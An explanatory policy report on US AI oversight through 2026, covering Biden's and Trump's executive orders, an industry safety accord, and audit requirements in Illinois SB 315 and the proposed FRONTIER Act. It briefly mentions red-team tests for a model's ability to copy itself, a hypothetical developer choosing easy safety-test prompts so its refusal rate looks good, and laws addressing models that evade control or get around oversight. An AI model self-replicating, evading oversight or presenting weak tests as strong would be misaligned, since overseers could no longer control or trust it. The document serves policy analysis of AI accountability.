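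Since nobody can be sure of a model's abilities before training it, the order also set provisional reporting thresholds based on computing power. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the general US threshold.

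Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The requirement applied to clusters in one data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs more slowly, but officials would still have known the main places where someone could train a reportable model within weeks. A company could have stayed below the cluster threshold by splitting its chips between two sites, but it would still have had to report the model.

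Developers had to tell the government about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to reduce the risks.

Biden directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for these tests. Until the guidelines existed, companies had to report any tests they had run in four areas: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had never tested whether its model could copy itself would have had no result to report.

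The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, including the power to collect information from companies. Biden invoked it to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Officials' ability to verify this would have been limited because they would have depended mainly on what the companies told them.

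### What was missing from the reports

Section 4.2 did not require a body independent of the developer to confirm that a report was accurate or complete. The order's definition of red-teaming did not require outside testers either, so a company could use its own staff.

The developer in the earlier chatbot example would have told the government that its model refused all 2,000 requests for help with biological weapons, and described its safeguards. If the safety team had written only requests that were easy to refuse, the report could still have been truthful. Officials might have noticed the problem if they had asked to see the requests, since the reporting duty covered "information, reports, or records". But section 4.2 gave them no right to query the model, repeat the tests or interview the team.

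The reporting duty still had some value. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, so a company would probably take more care over a report than over a blog post. Officials could also compare companies and ask why one had tested for a risk that another had ignored. This helps against dishonesty and obvious omissions, but not much against a team that sincerely believes its weak tests are good.

Section 4.1 of Biden's order gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to start work on "guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", especially harmful ones. The guidance could have given auditors better tests, but section 4.1 didn't require any developer to hire an auditor or pass the tests. The order also directed the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and to consult "third-party evaluators" as appropriate.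 These evaluators would advise the government on its tools rather than check a company's claims.

The closest thing to outside confirmation was a plan for cloud companies. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their computers to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. The reports would come from someone other than the developer, but they would establish only who the customer was and that the training took place. The plan did not cover American customers.

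Order 14110 lasted just under fifteen months. An audit requirement would have been simple to draft, for instance by making companies attach an independent auditor's statement to each report. It is less clear whether the Defense Production Act would have supported such a requirement, which is relevant to why the orders omitted audits.

### Order 14409: early access by agreement

PBS reported that Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May 2026 after objecting to the text, and signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) notes that the requested period of access to advanced models fell from 90 days in an earlier draft to about a month in the final order.

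Much of the final text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of computer networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists several network-defence tasks that agencies had to complete by 2 July, such as prioritising the cybersecurity of national security systems. The order's provisions on frontier models are all in section 3.

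These provisions apply to a "covered frontier model", which the order defines by cyber capability rather than by size or computing power. Agencies must develop classified benchmarks for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, then decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The deadline for the benchmarking process was 1 August, according to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

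A test of ability is in one way better than Biden's computing limit, because the NSA can designate an excellent hacking model even if it was trained with little computing power. Keeping the benchmark questions secret also prevents developers from training their models on them. But outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible, and a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is above it.

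The category also leaves out a lot, including any model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is mediocre at hacking. Order 14409 would therefore provide no check of the chatbot developer's claim about biological weapons unless its model was also good at cyberattacks.

### What the 30 days cover

Under the voluntary framework in section 3, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include operators of power grids or other critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

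The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before publication. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 March, the government could have it from 30 January. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that handed over the model on 27 February would still fit the framework, although testers would have only two days before the partners received it.

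A full 30 days would be about as long as the shorter audits at AAL-1, the lowest of the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. Good testers can learn a lot about how well a model can hack in that time. The order does not specify whether testers get the weights or can only send queries, and it does not mention access to internal documents or staff. It also does not set out what happens if they find something alarming. They can warn the developer, but section 3 gives them no power to delay the release.

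Early access makes more sense as a head start for defenders than as a check on developers. If an AI system will soon make it easier to break into hospital computers, hospitals benefit from having it first, whether or not anybody has audited its maker. But early access doesn't show whether the developer stored the weights securely or followed its own release procedure.

The NSA has people who understand cyberattacks, but choosing it also has a drawback, because the agency breaks into foreign computers and could have its own uses for a strong hacking model. The order partly addresses this by making access subject to rules on use, confidentiality and intellectual property, which the agencies and developers have to work out.

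Before the May draft, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines in the United States, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Section 3 rules this out because it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause does not rule out all mandatory audits, since a law could let a company release a model first and require an audit afterwards, but the voluntary framework does not require any.

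In practice, large developers may feel some pressure to take part. Ropes & Gray subtitled its analysis "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications", and a company that wants to sell AI to federal agencies would have a reason to agree when they ask to see a model. The pressure would be weaker on a company with no federal business, and it could disappear if officials lost interest.

### CAISI's place

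Order 14409 doesn't name CAISI, the NIST center that already tests models by agreement with developers, or give it any task or power of its own in the new framework. The lead departments are the Treasury, Defense (which the order calls the Department of War) and Homeland Security, and they consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. CAISI may well help behind the scenes.

CAISI can continue its own testing, because the order does not end its agreements. It could also examine dangers that the classified cyber benchmarks do not cover, such as help with biological weapons.

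Order 14409 doesn't require CAISI or the NSA to publish results, either. Agencies are to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so customers may never learn that a test took place. CAISI could stop publishing its findings without breaching the order, and the public couldn't use the order to sue for them, because it states that it creates no enforceable rights.

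Some results have to stay secret, but a short notice listing the model's version, the test dates and the risks examined would reveal little. It would let customers tell a model the government has tested from one whose developer never offered it for testing. It would also make it harder for a company to imply that the government had approved more than it examined.

### Order 14434: a change of name

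The White House's order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that aren't statutes. *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) gives the order's number as 14434.

"Super intelligence" in the order covers the same technology as "AI". The lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, and that agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. A program that ranks job applications is therefore "super intelligence" in a federal report, although AI developers usually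 reserve the word for systems that outperform people across many fields. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose legislative language on a federal definition of "super intelligence" and on changes to existing statutes. If Congress ever required audits, that definition could determine which companies needed one. For now, the order changes the term agencies use for the technology without changing developers' obligations.

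### The accord: a promise to hire an auditor

The promise to hire auditors comes from a separate document that AI companies signed the same day, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Some other reports list SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI.

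The accord has four points, which cover internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. A "morally binding" commitment gives the government nothing to enforce in court, and Semafor called it "nonbinding" in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor might violate US consumer protection law, which prohibits deceptive business claims, but failing to hire one would not itself violate that law.

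The companies largely decide what counts as an "external auditor". The deadlines they agreed to in December don't close the gap Desai identified over the auditor's qualifications and independence. They also don't specify what the auditor should examine, against which criteria, or with how much access.

Suppose one company hires an accounting firm to check who can copy its model weights. Another hires a team of specialists to spend four months testing its models, reading safety records and interviewing staff. A third signs a contract for an audit that starts in 2028. All three could report that they had hired an external auditor, even though the third audit might never happen and the second would reveal far more about the company's safety than the first.

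OpenAI and Anthropic already have arrangements for outside evaluators to work inside the company, and might try to count these as audits. That would be hard to justify if the evaluators can't report against fixed criteria or if the company controls their work. Nvidia has a different problem because its main business is chips. Its auditor could examine the AI models Nvidia develops, its chip security, or both, and the audit's value would depend heavily on that choice.

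### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published the list that evening, and Stan gives it. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls, and form an internal team to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

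There is no deadline for starting or finishing an audit. The board committee is unlikely to have much to read when it meets, because even an AAL-1 audit takes at least a few weeks and an AAL-2 audit takes months. An auditor hired on 31 December could probably give the committee a plan and some first impressions by the end of January.

The dates are also in an awkward order, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. A good auditor could use that month to point out weaknesses in the draft standards, but an auditor that helped write them would later be auditing its own advice. The companies could avoid this by having the auditor also apply outside criteria, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

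The list also doesn't require anyone to send the audit report to the government or publish it. The only body it names to review compliance is the company's own board committee. Its members may be independent of the chief executive, but they still owe duties to the company and its shareholders.

The promise would be easier to judge if the task force asked each company to name its auditor, publish the scope of the audit, and set a date for the first report. None of this would require new legislation or reveal trade secrets, and companies that had hired serious auditors would have little reason to object.

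| Measure | Who checks | What they check | Binding on developers? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | Developers test; the government receives their reports | Training plans, security of weights, red-team results | Yes, the reporting duty; no outside verification | No duty to publish the reports |
| Order 14409, June 2026 | Federal agencies; the NSA director decides which models are covered | Cyber capabilities | No | No duty to publish; the benchmarks are classified |
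| Order 14434, September 2026 | Nobody | Nothing; it changes federal vocabulary | No | Not applicable |
| The accord, September 2026, with dates added in December | An external auditor and a committee of the company's board | The auditor's scope is undefined; the committee reviews compliance | No | A roadmap for safety controls; no listed duty to publish audit findings |

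## Why did the executive orders leave mandatory audits out?

None of the orders gives a reason. Biden's Order 14110 mentions auditing several times, for example in connection with NIST guidance and automated decisions about public benefits, but doesn't explain why it doesn't require developers to get outside audits. Trump's Order 14409 doesn't mention audits at all. Any explanation is therefore an inference from the texts, officials' remarks about regulation in general, and press accounts that often rely on unnamed sources. Four explanations are plausible: the president lacked the legal power, auditing wasn't ready, officials didn't want binding rules, or companies lobbied against them.

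### What officials have said

The closest thing to a stated reason is in section 1 of Order 14409 (Federal Register text), where Trump refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's aims as advancing innovation, strengthening cybersecurity and keeping the United States the global leader in AI. Neither document calls audits burdensome, though readers could reasonably assume the administration thinks they are.

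Officials were blunter in the summer of 2026, but they were still talking about regulation in general. Trump told CNBC in July that AI needs some guardrails, "but you want to do as little as possible", according to The Edge Singapore. In August, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted (CyberScoop, *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI*, 2026).

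The same month, Trump told Punchbowl News that Congress wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business". A Reuters report published by Asharq Al-Awsat, *Trump Says Congress Wants to Regulate AI Industry ‘Out of Business’*, notes that one bill before Congress would have required independent security audits. An unsigned web article overstated this in its headline, *Trump Blocks Mandatory AI Audits* (2026). A remark in an interview doesn't block a bill, and neither article quotes Trump on audits.

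*Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) includes a contribution that quotes section 3(c) of Order 14409 as stopping agencies from "mandating pre-release code-audits", but those words are not in the official text. The clause provides only that section 3 does not authorise a licensing scheme, and section 5 preserves any powers agencies have under other laws.

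### Did the president have the power?

An executive order binds agencies, so if the president tells the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI companies, the department needs a statute that lets it demand them. Without one, a company can refuse and expect to win in court. In the classic case, President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court stopped the seizure because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

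Biden's Executive Order 14110 based its reporting duty on Section 705 of the Defense Production Act. That section lets the president demand information and reports, require companies to keep records, inspect their premises and property, and take sworn testimony, as needed to administer the Act. The order used only part of this power. Federal officials could arguably have visited a developer and compared its red-team report with the underlying records.

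Making the developer hire a private auditor would have been harder to justify. Government lawyers could have argued that an audited report is a more reliable kind of report. The company's lawyers would have replied that Congress gave the power of inspection to the government, and that a law about supplies for national defence doesn't cover the general safety of a chatbot. Critics already thought the reporting duty stretched the Act. Legal doubt is therefore a good explanation for why there were no private audits in 2023, but a poor one for why there were no government inspections.

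The government can also refuse to buy from companies that don't meet its conditions, and presidents have long used executive orders to set those conditions. They need a reasonable link to economical and efficient purchasing, and several courts blocked Biden's 2021 order requiring contractors' staff to be vaccinated against Covid-19 partly because they thought it went too far. A requirement to audit the product an agency is buying would be fairly easy to defend, but it would be harder to justify extending it to models the developer uses only internally.

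Section 10.1 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, to advise those agencies on their use of AI, including independent evaluation of vendors' claims. OMB's March 2024 memorandum required independent evaluation of AI that could affect people's safety or rights, with limited exceptions. But the evaluator could be the agency's own chief AI officer, oversight board or testing office, as long as it had not been directly involved in developing the system.

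Suppose a benefits agency bought software to flag suspicious claims. Under the memorandum, the agency would assess the software's likely effects and test it in realistic conditions, and another office in the agency would review the results, but nobody would have to visit the developer. This is sensible for a buyer, but ISO/IEC would call it a second-party check because the agency is the user. For generative AI, the memorandum encouraged agencies to ask vendors for test results, which could come from the vendor's own staff.

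OMB may have accepted internal reviewers because of a shortage of qualified outside auditors or the cost of hiring one for every system. Legal limits don't explain the choice, since OMB had the power to set stricter rules for agencies.

Legal limits explain even less about 2026, because the Trump administration had already used its purchasing and export-control powers. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that the government buy language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias, and a July 2025 order made this a contract condition. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) warns that standards from the voluntary framework could later become procurement requirements too.

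In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, and Anthropic disabled both models. Export controls would be an awkward basis for annual audits, but an administration with this much leverage over a leading developer could at least have told agencies to prefer vendors with an independent audit.

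### Was auditing ready?

Biden signed Order 14110 in October 2023, while the Commerce Department was still working out what to recommend about audits. In April 2023, the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, had asked the public how audits and other checks could make AI developers accountable. It received more than 1,400 comments and published its AI accountability report in March 2024.

NTIA recommended that federal agencies use existing or new powers to require independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI where needed. It also recommended that the government help write guidelines for audits and auditors, and invest in the people and tools to do the work. These recommendations imply that much of what a mandate needed was still missing five months after the order. The mention of new powers suggests that NTIA doubted whether existing law was sufficient, which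 also supports the legal explanation.

The report came after Order 14110, so it can't show what the order's drafters were thinking. But the order itself directed NIST to start work on auditing guidance, which is consistent with the drafters considering auditing immature. If they had required audits immediately, auditors would have had no agreed criteria to apply.

Biden's order, however, demanded test results even before NIST had finished its guidelines. It could have treated audits similarly, for instance by directing the Commerce Department to propose an audit rule a year after the guidelines appeared, if the law allowed one. The immaturity of auditing is a good reason for not requiring audits in 2023, but it doesn't explain why the order had no plan to require them later.

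Auditing was still immature in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI framework and concluded that the proposal's third-party audits relied on methods and materials that "do not yet exist". In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), the trade association NetChoice told legislators that neither companies nor auditors could meaningfully measure terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk".

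But the immaturity of auditing doesn't seem to be why the orders left mandatory audits out. Trump ordered tests before the method existed when he called for classified hacking benchmarks in Order 14409. In September, the White House welcomed six companies' promise to hire external auditors, so it probably didn't think audits were useless. Officials could reasonably have defended the accord by arguing that audits are worth trying but not yet ready to be required by law, but they didn't make that argument. Cairncross came closest with the remark about obsolete rules. That objection applies mainly to laws that prescribe particular tests, because a duty to hire an independent auditor would not go out of date in 48 hours.

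### The postponed signing

The administration considered a stricter approach in the spring of 2026. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which risky models would be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed safety. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026).

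The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews and then dropped the idea (Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026)). *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the think tank CSIS, adds that licensing and compulsory model sharing both met resistance from the tech industry and parts of the White House. Even the strict option was a government review of each model before release, and none of these accounts mentions a proposal to make companies hire outside auditors.

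By late May, the draft order was voluntary. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked version that already disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on 21 May but cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already on their way to Washington. Trump said the order "gets in the way" of the country's lead over China. An unnamed source gave a different explanation in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), saying that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was wanted by "doomers", a dismissive word for people who fear disaster from AI.

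David Sacks, an investor, was Trump's AI adviser inside the White House until March and still advised from outside. According to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), he secured a voluntary framework and a 30-day limit while others pushed to make the framework mandatory. Tech Policy Press reported that even after the draft disclaimed licensing, Sacks had worried that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory.

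The postponement is strong but indirect evidence about audits. There was no audit clause for Trump to remove, but if he wouldn't sign an order for a voluntary review lasting up to 90 days, a compulsory audit would have had little chance.

Trump gave concern about China as a reason, and he may well have meant it. It is a stronger argument against reviews before release than against audits. A 90-day review could delay a product by three months, whereas a developer can keep releasing models during an annual audit, although the audit would still take up staff time. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, has also noted that China introduced more than half a dozen binding AI rules in four years while its companies largely caught up with American ones. Chinese companies might have done even better without those rules, but their progress makes it hard to argue that any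 binding rule would cause the US to fall behind.

The preference for voluntary cooperation was not entirely settled either. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a faction, reportedly including Bessent, that wanted Trump to sign the May draft. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the resulting framework is voluntary "in name only". On the day Trump announced the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Yet *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White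 House was considering giving the accord legal force.

Opposition to regulation is a much weaker explanation for the omission in Biden's order, which imposed a compulsory reporting duty over the objections of people who wanted a lighter approach. In July 2023, seven companies had also voluntarily promised the administration that they would let independent experts do some of their security testing. Officials may have thought that these promises made an audit duty less urgent, but that is a guess.

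### Lobbying and access

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Sacks all spoke with Trump before the May postponement, between the night before the ceremony and that morning, according to Axios. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the three persuaded the White House to call off the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed the administration to shelve it, PYMNTS reported.

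Companies also tried to influence the details. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted to cut the 90-day access period to 14 days. The signed order allows up to 30, so they got most of the reduction they wanted. In late July, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the testing framework and submitted edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). *Trump Blocks Mandatory AI Audits* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the first. These totals reflect the companies' overall lobbying effort and don't show what they asked for.

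The AI companies didn't all want the same thing. OpenAI supported the order that Sacks helped to stop, a source told Semafor. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the Illinois audit law, which the state enacted "despite strong opposition by the Trump administration" to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It would be odd for them to support mandatory audits in Illinois and fight them in Washington, although companies sometimes support a rule in public and work to weaken it in private. Large developers might also favour audits out of self-interest, since they can afford them more easily than smaller rivals.

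NetChoice lobbied most directly against mandatory audits, but its testimony addressed Illinois legislators, not the White House. The reported dispute in Washington was about government access to models.

Lobbying is also hard to separate from Trump's own views. If the unnamed source was right that Trump hates regulation, Sacks and the executives were telling him what he already believed. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and more than 60 allies of the president's movement urged Trump to require testing of advanced models, but failed. Access to Trump probably helped to delay the order and shorten the review period, but it is less likely to explain the lack of an audit duty.

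The evidence of industry influence is even weaker for 2023. AI executives met Biden's officials and signed the July commitments, so they had opportunities to object to audits. But in May of that year, Sam Altman had told a Senate committee that Congress should require independent audits of AI models. OpenAI or other companies could still have objected privately, but there is no good evidence that lobbying removed an audit requirement from Biden's order.

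### What fits 2023 and what fits 2026

Doubtful legal authority and immature auditing methods seem to have been the main reasons the 2023 order left mandatory audits out. By March 2024, Biden's Commerce Department was recommending compulsory independent evaluations, so his administration would probably have required audits if Congress had clearly given the president that power and NIST had written some criteria. This conclusion is tentative because it relies on documents published after the order, without any direct statement from the people who wrote it.

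Trump would probably have left the same power unused in June 2026. He had just refused to sign a voluntary scheme, and officials kept presenting binding rules as a threat to American companies. The evidence that leaving out mandatory audits was a policy choice is therefore much stronger in 2026, and industry lobbying contributed to that choice. New legal powers and better audit methods would have removed two practical objections, but not the political objection.

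## Which US states and bills in Congress require audits?

Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to have outside audits, and the requirement doesn't start until 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Levi and colleagues describe it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require a yearly audit. A US House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits nationwide, but as introduced it would also stop Illinois from requiring its own.

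### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Senate, requires audits of any "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (the general threshold in Biden's order) and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue test exempts small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on training but had only $400 million in revenue would not need an audit.

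Every year, the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section requires it to publish and follow a safety framework, issue a transparency report with each new model, send the state a summary of each risk assessment for internal use of its models, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control, so the definition doesn't cover a biased hiring tool.

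The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including risk thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, and models that get around oversight during internal use. Covering internal use is a strength. But Illinois doesn't set the thresholds or safeguards, so the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework.

Suppose the chatbot developer's framework promises 2,000 test requests for help with biological weapons before each release. If the safety team wrote only easy ones, the auditor could still report that the developer followed its framework. The auditor could also ask whether the published refusal rate was misleading, but the Act exempts a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption might protect a team that sincerely believed in its weak tests.

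The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the audit doesn't directly cover it. The duty also covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face breach would not have qualified on that ground.

### Who may audit, and what they may see

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, so Anthropic's investment in Goodfire would seem to bar Goodfire from auditing Anthropic. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The text sets no cooling-off period for staff who recently left the developer and no limit on how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client. It also doesn't require auditors to have a state licence or registration, unlike the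 separate scheme California is building.

The developer has to give the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and make the auditor read documents on its premises. The clause doesn't mention interviews or access to the models. An auditor could argue that it needs to talk to the staff who operate internal controls to assess them, as the Act requires, but clearer text would have made that argument unnecessary.

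The report must describe the methods used, the evidence reviewed, any material departures from section 10 and any conflicts of interest the auditors have. The lead auditor signs it, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor. In the Senate-passed text, the duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor who started work that month would have little compliance to examine. The text sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

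Only the state attorney general can sue over a missed audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit lasting several months costs $1 million or more, so the fine for skipping a first audit might be no more than the price of the audit. The fines alone give large developers little reason to comply, though they would probably do so anyway to avoid bad publicity.

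### How audits dropped out of the California and New York laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, rely on disclosure. Neither requires annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the common duties under such laws as transparency reports, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports, all of which the developer prepares. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies power to verify their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

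Early drafts of both laws required audits, as did the California bill that preceded them. SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he complained that the bill singled out the most expensive models, whatever their use, and could give the public a false sense of security, but he did not object to the audits in particular.

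An early version of SB 53 brought back the audit requirement with a start date of 2030, but the final version left it out. New York's original RAISE bill also required a yearly audit, but legislators removed it before passing the bill in June 2025. Legislators most likely gave up the audits in bargaining. SB 53's sponsor needed the signature of a governor who had already vetoed one bill, and an audit five years away was easy to give up. Opponents could also reasonably have pointed to the shortage of auditors and agreed criteria.

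Illinois then reused much of the wording of SB 1047's audit clause, including the assessment of internal controls and the lead auditor's signature. One advantage of the delay was that by 2026 SB 53 required the large developers to publish frameworks that an auditor could check them against.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill grew out of a much larger discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. That 269-page draft already had an audit clause, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, but the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

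The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two kinds of outside check. The first is a yearly compliance audit for "large" developers, which closely follows the Illinois clause but improves on it in two ways. The bill gives the auditor access to personnel and systems as well as materials, and it directs a new under secretary in the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks. If those requirements were demanding enough, a developer could no longer pass the audit by keeping very modest promises.

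The second, more extensive check applies only to "very large" developers, which would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the under secretary. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only internally, and would report at least every six months. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to tell the government. This would do much to solve the problem of outdated audit findings. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings.

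| | Illinois SB 315, Senate-passed text | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered (all with a model above 10²⁶ operations) | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
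| Main question | Did the developer follow section 10, including its own framework? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who approves the auditor | Nobody | Nobody | The under secretary |
| Start | January 2028 | One year after enactment | One year after the first licence for an IVO with capacity |
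| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The weak point is the standard the IVO has to apply, which treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Auditors have no accepted way to estimate either. If two models each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, the more useful one could pass and the other fail, although people would be no safer with the one that passed. A fixed limit on risk would be simpler to apply, though the IVO would still have to estimate the risk.

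IVOs would have mixed incentives. The developer would hire its IVO, and the bill doesn't provide for anyone else to pay. But the under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. However, a licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This immunity is broader than the safe harbour Brundage and colleagues favour, because it would also protect auditors who were merely careless.

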